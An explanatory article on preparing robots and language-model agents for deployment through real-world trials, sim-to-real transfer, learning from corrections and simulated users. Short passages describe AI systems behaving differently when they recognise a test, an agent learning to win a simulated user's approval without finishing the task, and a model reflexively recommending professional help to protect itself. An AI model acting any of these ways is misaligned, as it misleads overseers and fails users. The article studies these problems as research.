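# Training AI judgment in real, unpredictable environments before wide deployment

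## What does it mean to train an AI's judgment in the real world before deployment?

Before developers release an AI system widely, they can let it act in a small part of the real world. It might drive on a few streets, work in a few homes or handle one shop's orders, while people watch and its mistakes stay small enough to correct. Makers of robots and self-driving cars have long worked this way. Developers of language-model agents, programs that use a text-generating model to take actions such as sending messages or spending money, have begun to do the same. The practice has two purposes, which are easy to confuse. The system may learn from unscripted events, and people may find out how it behaves.

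The American company Sunday, for example, announced that it would not sell its mobile household robot, Memo, until it had finished a trial in homes during 2026 and applied what it learned to the production version. The trial began that autumn. 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo spent several weeks folding clothes in 20 homes it had never entered before, for families Sunday had picked from a waiting list. Remote operators could take over when the robot got stuck.

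Laundry is useful for training a robot's judgment because it varies so much. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains that fabric crumples and creases in ways that robots still struggle with. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which describes the software inside the robot Memo, says that some parts of a garment hide others and that garments rarely turn up in the same state twice. Memo also shares its workspace with the household, including children.

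Memo has learned a *policy*, a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. If *o* is the observation and *a* is the action, a policy is a function *a* = π(*o*) or, where the system chooses partly at random, a probability π(*a* | *o*) for each possible action. The rule is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network (the "model"), which are set by training rather than by hand. Sunday starts with imitation. People wear sensor gloves while they do chores in their own homes, and the recordings serve as examples. Another method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. That takes many attempts, a lot of them bad, so developers often run it in a *simulator*, a program that computes the results of an action. Some simulators, called *world models*, are themselves learned from data, often by predicting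 video.

### Judgment, skill and rules

*Judgment* means choosing well where no explicit rule settles what to do. Most of what Sunday's robot Memo does is not judgment in this sense. Sunday graded Memo's folds on a fixed five-star scale, taking off a star if, for instance, edges that should meet were more than two inches apart. Scoring well on that scale shows skill. Families in the trial could also use an app to assign more than 20 types of clothing to four piles, and sorting clothes accordingly is following rules. Memo needs judgment when the rules don't cover a situation, such as when a shirt in the basket is still damp or a child is holding one sleeve and won't let go.

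When Sunday tested folding in July 2026, it excluded some of the awkward cases (socks, bras and underwear) because people normally pair, sort or hang them. That is a sensible way to measure folding, but it also means that a laundry robot uses a good deal of skill and rather little judgment. Anyone who argues that better folding shows better judgment therefore needs further evidence.

At least one developer of language models has stated judgment as the aim. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long description of the character it wants its model Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith write, "We generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules." They grant that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make the most sense when errors would be severe enough that predictability becomes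 critical, when a model's own judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. They therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions.

Anthropic favors judgment partly because rules fail to anticipate every situation, and partly because it thinks training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. For example, if developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the person, the model may develop a broader tendency to put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, describes the alternative as applying broad principles "rather than mechanically following specific rules".

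Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgment without a checklist. The comparison leaves open where a model's experience should come from. A senior surgeon got hers by operating on real patients under supervision for years. Askell and Carlsmith also concede that relying on judgment reduces "evaluability". A single breach shows that a system has broken a rule, but showing that it judges well requires observing it in many different situations, including ones nobody thought to write down. Real-world practice matters here because test authors can only supply situations they have thought of.

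### Four conditions

Practice before release requires a setting that is physically real, unpredictable, observable by the people in charge, and forgiving enough for them to correct errors.

Simulations differ from the physical world in ways that make behavior learned in one fail in the other. These differences are called the *reality gap*, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes them to the abstractions and approximations in every simulation. For example, a simulated sleeve bends as the program computes, even if real cotton would bend differently. Robots may also behave differently if they can recognize a simulation. Language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot-safety laboratory, expect advanced robot models to become similarly sensitive to environments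 that look and feel simulated. If this forecast is correct, good conduct in a simulator will be weak evidence of conduct anywhere else.

The condition "physically real" has to be read somewhat loosely to cover software. Alt and colleagues use the term "physical AI" only for systems that act on the physical world directly, not for those that act through people. An agent that runs a shop by instructing its staff falls outside their definition, but its customers and its money are real. In either case, the condition requires that the system's actions change something outside the computer.

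A real room can be as tame as a simulated one. If engineers choose the shirt, lay it on the same table every time and keep everyone else out, the robot is rehearsing. Sunday describes the result as overfitting, by which it means that a model becomes more reliable in-house without becoming more reliable in the wild, and it measures the problem with a simple difference:

generalization gap = success rate in familiar conditions − success rate in unfamiliar conditions

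A hypothetical robot folds 95 of 100 shirts in the workshop but only 60 of 100 in strangers' bedrooms. The drop of 35 percentage points comes from *distribution shift*, a change between the situations a system encountered in training or testing and those it encounters later. Tests in a rehearsed setting like the workshop can't reveal the drop because they don't measure how the robot performs in bedrooms.

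Observation lets people learn from a system's errors. If no one is watching, a robot that ruins a blouse may go on ruining blouses for weeks. Observation also makes *intervention* possible, which means a human taking over or correcting the system while it acts. For that, people need to see what the system is about to do as well as the outcome, or they will usually step in too late. Families using Sunday's robot, Memo, could give it orders but could not tell what it would do next, so Sunday added a running display of the robot's current task to the app.

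Laundry is a forgiving task because a badly folded shirt can be folded again. Sunday made its robot, Memo, forgiving too. The company trains Memo to move at half a person's natural pace for most tasks. Its arms give way when someone pushes them, and it stays upright if the power fails. Mistakes in other household jobs can be harder to correct. An *irreversible error* causes harm that nobody can undo or removes the ability to correct the system. Alt and colleagues consider irreversibility the most dangerous property of physical AI, and give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler. They add that nobody yet knows how to write down all the safe states of a kitchen with a child in it. If so, developers cannot fully establish in advance that a setting is forgiving, so they have to make a reasonable guess and keep someone nearby who can switch the robot off.

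European law has requirements similar to the last two conditions. For real-world tests of high-risk systems, *Article 60* of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight by suitably qualified people and predictions, recommendations or decisions that "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". *Recital 141* describes the second requirement as an additional safeguard. Its wording suits a program that recommends whom to hire better than it suits a robot, because a manager can disregard a recommendation but not a glass that a robot has broken.

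The conditions also conflict, because every safeguard that makes a trial more forgiving makes it less like ordinary use. If a robot spends weeks folding at half speed with an operator on call, the trial is good evidence of how it performs under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how it would perform at full speed without an operator.

### Training and testing

In the notation above, training changes the system by replacing its policy π with a new policy π′, while a test leaves π unchanged and produces an estimate of how well it performs. *Real-stakes testing* means letting a system act where its errors have real consequences, on a limited scale and under observation, whether or not the system learns from the experience. *Article 60a*, which a 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, concerns testing rather than training. It lets member states permit real-world trials of certain products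 for the purpose of "assessing and verifying" that they meet the Act's requirements.

By this standard, Memo's stay in the 20 homes was mainly a test. Sunday did not retrain the model for any of them. Even the families' sorting preferences were given to the model as input, along with the sensor data, and did not change its weights. A language-model agent that keeps notes from one day to the next adapts in much the same way, by changing its notes rather than its policy. But 周 reports that Sunday also temporarily fitted the robots with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to collect data for training a later system that will use only cameras.

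Weave Robotics makes a stationary laundry robot called Isaac 0. When the robot meets a garment or an error it cannot resolve, a human operator makes a five-to-ten-second adjustment and hands back control. Weave then uses the data from the episode in training, according to Electronics360.

In general, a test becomes training when engineers use what went wrong to retrain the robot. When the robot fails or a person intervenes, a log records what the robot observed and did. Someone marks the point where it went wrong, unless the intervention already shows a better action. Engineers add the example to the training data, retrain, and run the new version on other cases to check that the fix works and hasn't made something else worse. Sunday runs this loop because some failures appear only after a policy has run repeatedly in the real world. The company's quickest round takes five hours, including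 the graded evaluation and the statistics.

Once engineers have trained a robot on its failures in a particular home, testing it there no longer shows how it would cope in an unfamiliar one, so they need to test it in new homes. A company that reports that its robot learned from real homes and also works in them should therefore base the two claims on different homes.

Developers can also use *adversarial training*, in which they search for inputs or situations that make a system fail and train the system on those. An engineer can do this by hand by tugging at a shirt while a robot is halfway through folding it, finding a tug that makes the robot fail, and adding that case to the training data.

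### The order of exposure

Developers usually take an AI system from the laboratory to customers in six stages, which differ in how much a mistake can affect.

| Stage | What the system does | What a mistake can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Acts inside a program | Nothing outside the computer |
| Recorded data | Proposes actions for situations already past | Nothing; the recording runs on regardless |
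| Silent running | Proposes actions live while a human does the job | Nothing; only the human's action takes effect |
| Supervised action | Acts while a person stands ready to intervene | Real things, within the supervisor's reach |
| Limited release | Acts for a few users or in a small area | Real things, for few people |
| Wide release | Acts wherever customers use it | Real things, perhaps in many places at once |

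The largest step is from silent running to supervised action. During silent running, if the policy would have pulled a shirt's left sleeve but the person pulls the right one, the next image shows the right sleeve pulled, so the policy never has to deal with the result of its own choice. Under supervision it does, for the first time outside a simulator. European law makes a similar distinction. The text of the AI Act in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

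Actual programs skip or repeat stages. Silent running suits a car, whose computer can plan a route through a junction while a human steers, but a robot that only watches someone fold clothes never learns whether its own grip would have held. Sunday went from training metrics and simulation to tests of particular abilities, then to endurance runs in offices and homes, and then to the families. By then it had spent more than 4,400 hours evaluating the robot on real clothes. Weave ran early versions of Isaac 0 in commercial settings for months before moving it into homes, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, and kept remote specialists on hand afterwards. Both companies used *staged exposure*, in which developers gradually widen a system's freedom or reach as its record improves.

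Training an AI in the real world takes time and money and exposes people outside the company to some risk. A simulator allows unlimited attempts without breaking anything. World models might narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and adversarial training targets a system's weak points directly instead of waiting for them to appear in real use. Real-world training is therefore justified only if the system learns something from it that it wouldn't learn from these methods, or if people learn something about the system that they would otherwise miss.

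The second question is what limits such practice. A failure that occurs once in a million folds will probably not occur in 20 homes, and a system can draw the wrong lesson from a bad choice that happened to turn out well. Alt and colleagues point out that real-world safety training is slow and expensive, and that many unsafe scenarios cannot ethically be reproduced. A system therefore cannot practice in many of the situations where its judgment matters most.

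## Why does behaviour learned in simulation fail in the world?

A policy that trains in a simulator learns what works under the simulator's rules, which differ from the world's in many small ways. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* divides the gap into parts and lists typical symptoms. These parts matter most for a robot that works near people:

| Part of the gap | Common simplification | What can go wrong in the world |
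|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at single points, with simple friction formulas | Things slip out of a grip that held in simulation |
| Sensors | Random noise of one fixed size | Real noise varies with light, distance and motion, and the robot misreads the scene |
| Delays | Motors respond at once and no message gets lost | Movements become late, jerky or unstable |
| Wear and power | Parts never age and the battery never weakens | Performance drifts, and joints push less hard than expected |
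| Appearance | Tidy rooms, coarse shapes, generic materials | The robot fails to recognize objects or gets lost |
| Other people | Preset paths and basic reactions | The policy relies on people doing things they don't do |

Some of these simplifications save computing time. Smaller time steps make simulated motion more accurate but slow the simulation, and much of a simulator's appeal is that it can run thousands of robots at once. Other gaps would remain even on a faster computer. Friction and mass are hard to measure and can change with use. Some physical processes, such as turbulent air, are chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting conditions can lead to quite a different outcome. Safety measures can also widen the gap. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls that it may not cross, and if they leave these out of the simulator, the policy will not have been trained with them.

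A simulator doesn't have to be right about everything. The same review separates the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between how well one policy does in the simulator and how well it does in the world:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the average total reward the policy π earns. If a robot never looks at the ceiling, a badly drawn ceiling adds to the reality gap and leaves the performance gap at zero. But a short motor delay, which may look trivial, can make a fast robot unstable.

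### How small errors grow

Suppose that at every step the simulator and the world produce different next states with probability at most δ. If the two runs are matched as closely as possible, they agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H, which gives

chance of diverging ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^H

With δ = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the limit is 63%. A robot that chooses ten actions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

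Turning this into lost performance takes two more assumptions. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for only γ^t of its value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The total can then never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far the simulator's estimate of a policy's total can be from the truth, provided that the simulator gets the rewards themselves right:

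|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) represents the number of steps that matter, since the runs can diverge at any of them, and the other represents the future reward that a divergence can eliminate. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 9.9 out of a possible 100.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that this formula overcounts because it counts runs that have already diverged as diverging again. The paper's exact limit, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), comes to 9.0 in the same example. The correction matters more for a worse simulator. At δ = 0.01, the old formula gives 99, nearly the whole reward, and the new one gives about 50.

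All of these figures are worst cases. Lobel and Parr reach their limit with an artificial example in which one state gives the full reward forever and another gives none. In one version the system never leaves the good state, and in the other it falls into the bad one with probability δ at each step. A robot carrying a glass over a stone floor is in roughly this position. A robot folding laundry usually isn't, because it can smooth out a sleeve that lands an inch off.

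The formulas are also hard to apply. A real robot's position almost never matches the simulated one exactly, so engineers have to decide which small differences to ignore before δ is meaningful. It also has to hold in every state and for every action, and a simulator that is accurate wherever engineers checked it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

### What imitation leaves out

Imitation has a separate problem that would arise even if the simulator were perfect. People who record themselves doing chores, as they do for Sunday's robot Memo, are mostly competent, so the recordings contain few of the messes that a clumsy robot makes. After one mistake, the robot may face a mess unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

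*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that an expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps, so the total extra cost can reach the order of εT².

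If the learner's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first limit is 10, out of a possible 100. If u is 5, the second limit is 0.5.

Their training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), puts the learner's own states into the training data:

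1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the examples.
2. The policy acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken there.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains, and goes back to step 2.

This is a good argument for letting a system practice on its own mistakes, but it doesn't show that the practice has to happen in the real world. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., and in each the policy trained in the same game it would later play.

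A simulator would also be enough for a robot if it correctly computed the consequences of mistakes. World models do this poorly. *VLAW* (2026) describes them as over-optimistic, because successful demonstrations dominate their training data, and as poor at simulating frequent contact and deformable objects. A shirt sliding off a table during a failed fold involves all of these difficulties.

The argument also depends on being able to repair mistakes. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to the order of εT², so the guarantee is weakest for these errors.

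### How training exploits a simulator

Reinforcement learning makes a simulator's errors more damaging because it searches for any actions that score well, including those that score well only because of the errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) cites a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the best solutions found in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly.

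This can happen even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose ten ways of folding a shirt all deserve 50 points, and a simulator scores each one 10 points too high or too low at random. An algorithm that picks the highest score will almost certainly pick a fold rated 60. In the world that fold earns 50. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the general effect *simulation optimization bias* and proves that it is never negative:

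E[max Ĵ] − max E[J] ≥ 0

The best score found in a sample of simulated conditions is, on average, at least as high as the best score any single policy could achieve across all the simulated conditions. Developers should therefore expect a policy's performance in the world to be worse than its final simulator score.

World models give an algorithm more errors to exploit. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. Such a model builds each predicted video frame on its own earlier ones, so early errors grow. Training adds to the problem because the changing policy starts to take actions that were rare in the world model's training data. If the algorithm rewards the false successes, it trains the robot to produce more of them.

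Jiang and colleagues reduced the damage in two main ways. They started many of the predicted runs close to the decisive moment of a task, so errors had fewer steps in which to grow. They also stopped partway through to collect 1,000 new runs with the changed policy, which they used to update the world model. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks that stood in for reality, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that simply relied on its world model reached 50.9% with the same amount of data and gained nothing on the longest tasks. Some of the improvement came from a better world model, but the result on the longest tasks is what we would expect if errors compound.

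### Training across many simulators

*Domain randomization* means training one policy across many simulators that differ in properties such as friction, mass, lighting and delays. A behaviour that depends on one friction value then fails in most of the simulators, so training is unlikely to reinforce it. The method has helped produce robot hands that manipulate objects, four-legged robots that walk over rough ground, and drones that race at champion level.

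*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) offers a theory of why domain randomization works without any real-world data. In the theory, each training run takes place in a world drawn from a set of possible worlds, and the policy gets no input identifying which one. A policy with memory can use its early steps to work this out. If the set is finite, or varies smoothly enough, the policy's average loss per step, compared with the best possible behavior, shrinks towards zero as runs get longer.

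Randomizing a simulation only helps if the real world resembles one of the variations. Varying the stiffness of a rigid robot's joints, for example, won't produce a simulated shirt that crumples. Engineers also have to think of a variation before they can include it, which rules out most of what a toddler might do. If the ranges are wide, a policy that must cope with both ice and rubber may move more cautiously than either floor requires. Researchers sometimes use real recordings to choose the ranges, so even training that takes place entirely in simulation can depend on real-world data.

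A deliberately varied simulator can also be better for training than for testing. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) credits "wrong" but varied simulators with dramatic progress in training. Standard evaluation methods instead assume that a good simulator closely matches reality, although the paper raises the possibility that mismatch could sometimes help evaluation too.

### Simulated people

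For a language-model agent, much of the unpredictability comes from the people it deals with. Hiring people for thousands of practice conversations is expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. This creates another reality gap, because simulated users don't behave exactly like real ones.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested medical chatbots with both real people and simulated patients. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name possibly relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would,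 usually an internet search. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patient in 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Real people using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot chose the right care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming conditions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

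The simulated patients' accuracy was also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues compared accuracy scenario by scenario. Where simulated patients were ten points more accurate at choosing care, real people were only two to three points more accurate. For naming conditions, higher accuracy among simulated patients did not go with higher accuracy among real people. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of chatbot and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

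Those chatbots date from 2024, but newer models also make unrealistic users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and shop customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, most of whom were easier to serve. The simulated users offered all the details up front and seldom complained. Short messages made up 29% of the human turns, but only 1% of the turns when GPT-4o played the user.

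When Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more realistically with a prompt based on what they had learned about real users, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The people in this study were also playing roles, and none of them stood to lose a real flight, so the gap between the model and actual customers could be larger or smaller.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap, with success rates of 82% to 84% when leading models play the customer and 63.6% with real people. The human figure is the same as in the earlier study, but the paper names a newer agent, GPT-5.5. If the figure was taken from that study, part of the gap may come from the better agent. This affects the paper's comparison among simulators less. That comparison favors simulators trained specifically to imitate users, which all came within 10.3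 points of the human figure.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 39.0%. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and extreme results tend to move closer to the average when repeated.

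Their comparison of dialects is harder to explain that way. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users were a worse guide to the second group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users in coding and writing tasks.

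An agent that trains with simulated people can exploit them much as a robot exploits faulty physics. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that agrees with the agent's errors, so the agent learns to win approval without completing the task.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how training with a simulated user affects an assistant's performance with real people. They trained copies of one small model by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. The assistant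 trained with the role-playing model beat the original model 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% of the time.

The assistant trained with the role-player had improved a great deal at the task it trained on, scoring 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player, but it scored only 72.9 with the more realistic user. The other assistant, which had never trained with the role-player, scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the more realistic user.

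Suh and colleagues also tried something close to domain randomization, giving the role-player varied personalities such as an impatient one. On a separate set of real user requests, the assistant trained this way had a 61.3% win rate over the original model, compared with 55.4% after training with the plain role-player and 68.4% after training with the imitator of real users. The imitator's advantage over the plain role-player was greatest in creative writing and undetectable in math and coding, where there is usually a correct answer. If that pattern holds more widely, training with unrealistic users harms an assistant's judgment more than its technical skill.

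The better assistant practiced only on a simulator built from records of real people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. That weakens the case for real-world training, since good records may supply much of what an assistant needs. But the people in those records could not react to mistakes that only the new assistant makes.

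## How does a machine learn from its own mistakes in the real world?

DAgger lets a robot learn from its own mistakes, but it requires a lot of work from an expert. The robot can't imitate recordings of its own attempts instead, because it would repeat its mistakes.

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), a method for training a model on both good and bad attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

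### The training loop

Engineers first train the model on demonstrations of one job, such as folding laundry. They then go through these steps one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the job, usually hundreds of times. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot errs.
2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Engineers train a second network, the *value function*, to predict from the camera images how much of the job remains at any moment.
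4. They use these predictions to compute each action's *advantage*, which Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, define as how much better than expected the action turned out.
5. They retrain the policy on all the actions, with a label on each one that marks it as good or bad.

The value function rests on a simple reward. Each step costs one point, a successful finish costs nothing more, and a failure costs a large fixed penalty. The value V(o) is the total the robot can expect from observation o until the end of the attempt. If success is certain and 1,000 steps remain, V is −1,000, and any risk of failure pushes it lower. (Amin and colleagues rescaled the numbers to lie between −1 and 0.)

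The advantage compares the prediction before an action with what happened next:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + value after those steps − value before them

A(o_t, a_t) = (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

For practice on the robot, N was 50 steps, or about one second, because the arms receive 50 commands a second. The robot loses 50 points for each second of work. If that second shortens the rest of the task by 50 steps, the advantage is zero, which means the action was as good as expected.

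During retraining, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" along with the camera images, so it learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot is working, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive". This lets engineers keep the bad attempts in the training data without having the robot copy them. They generally set the cutoff so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10% did. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the operator was right.

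### One botched fold

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot is folding a T-shirt, and any action with an advantage above zero counts as good.

| What happens | Value before | Value one second later | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot smooths the shirt flat | −1,050 | −980 | −50 − 980 + 1,050 = +20 | Positive |
| Robot pinches two layers instead of one | −980 | −1,400 | −50 − 1,400 + 980 = −470 | Negative |
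| Robot drags the bunched sleeve across | −1,400 | −1,380 | −50 − 1,380 + 1,400 = −30 | Negative |
| Operator takes over and shakes the shirt out | – | – | Not needed | Positive |
| Robot folds the sleeve in | −900 | −830 | −50 − 830 + 900 = +20 | Positive |

Dragging the sleeve visibly ruins the fold, but the value function attributes most of the failure to the pinch, which caught two layers of the shirt together. The human label covers only the attempt as a whole, so it doesn't identify the pinch as the mistake. But in earlier attempts, shirts lying flat usually ended up folded about 20 seconds later, while shirts with two layers caught together often took longer or ended in failure. The predicted value therefore drops at the pinch.

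Working out which action caused a later result is called *credit assignment*. Physical Intelligence's web article *π∗0.6* (2025) gives an example from making coffee. A robot struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds, into an espresso machine because it picked it up at a bad angle several seconds earlier. Practicing the insertion wouldn't help much if the robot kept picking up the portafilter badly.

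After retraining, the policy associates the two-layer pinch with "negative" and a clean pinch with "positive", so it should pinch a single layer more often. It also has an example of how to fix a bunched shirt. A single fold changes the policy very little, so the engineers collect hundreds.

### What the robots gained

Amin and colleagues compared each final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the job. They measured success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour.

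| Job and time limit | Attempts collected on real robots | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, none with corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
| Varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
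| Box assembly, 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after falling in the first round; about 90% success at folding and at labeling |

The robot practiced on 11 types of laundry, but the researchers scored it on one of the hardest, the button-up shirt. That was the only job in the table where the success rate stayed below 90%.

The trained robots also ran for long stretches. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. (The web article describes a longer day, from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night.) Another worked for more than two hours without interruption in an unfamiliar home, folding 50 items of laundry it had never handled. A third assembled and labeled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs show that the policies can keep working for long periods, but the evidence that practice improved them comes from the timed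 comparisons.

Data from paying customers can also help. Physical Intelligence later reported that training a related model with added data from Weave, the maker of the laundry robot Isaac 0, cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

### Practice or coaching?

The T-shirt experiment is the clearest evidence that a robot can improve without anyone showing it what to do. The robot learned only from its own attempts and the success labels, without corrections. Most of the gain was in speed. Corrections had become hard to give anyway, because the robot was approaching the speed of the expert who would have given them.

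The espresso, varied-laundry and box results mix the two kinds of data, so they don't show how much each contributed. Another experiment separates them less clearly than it appears to. Amin and colleagues laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of training, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. They report in the main text that they used no intervention data, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment.

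In their view, corrections fix large mistakes and practice refines the details. An operator who takes over halfway through a fold disrupts it, and she can't do much about a robot that works correctly but slowly.

*Fleet learning* means pooling the experience of many robots to train one shared policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a later experiment that separates the stages of training more clearly. Fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots learned five tabletop jobs in three stages. Their average success rate was 36.3% after training on demonstrations and 81.0% after training on human corrections. In the last stage, the robots practiced without further demonstrations or corrections, and the average reached 97.3%.

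| Job | Robots in the last stage | Success before it | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six people operating the robots by remote control did worse than the policies on every job, by 16.7 percentage points on average, so practice improved the policies beyond what human operators could demonstrate on that equipment. But practice began from a policy that human corrections had already made fairly good, so we can't tell from this experiment how far the robots would have got by practicing from 36.3%.

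### Learning from failure without copying it

The fleet used its failures differently from RECAP. It had no value function, and the policy imitated only successful attempts. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt and searched the fleet's successes for similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on what the successful robots had done in those moments. For example, if a robot fumbled a charging cable, the policy would train more on recordings of other robots handling the cable well.

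Training with this search raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7% on 16 robots packing phones. Training without it, using successes indiscriminately, lowered the rate to 64.2%.

Small fleets had the same problem even with the search. A fleet of eight robots ended up performing worse than its starting policy on both phone packing and stool assembly, perhaps because it had too few successes to cover all the ways of failing. Each robot practiced for the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so larger fleets also collected more data. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the variety of 96 robots and how much from the number of attempts.

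The researchers also tried one round of RECAP, a rival method, with human corrections on the phone-packing job. Success fell from 79.2% to 75.0%. The drop shows that more real experience can make a policy worse, but it isn't decisive evidence against RECAP. The researchers used their own version of the method, and Amin and colleagues had seen box assembly get slower after one round and then improve after the second.

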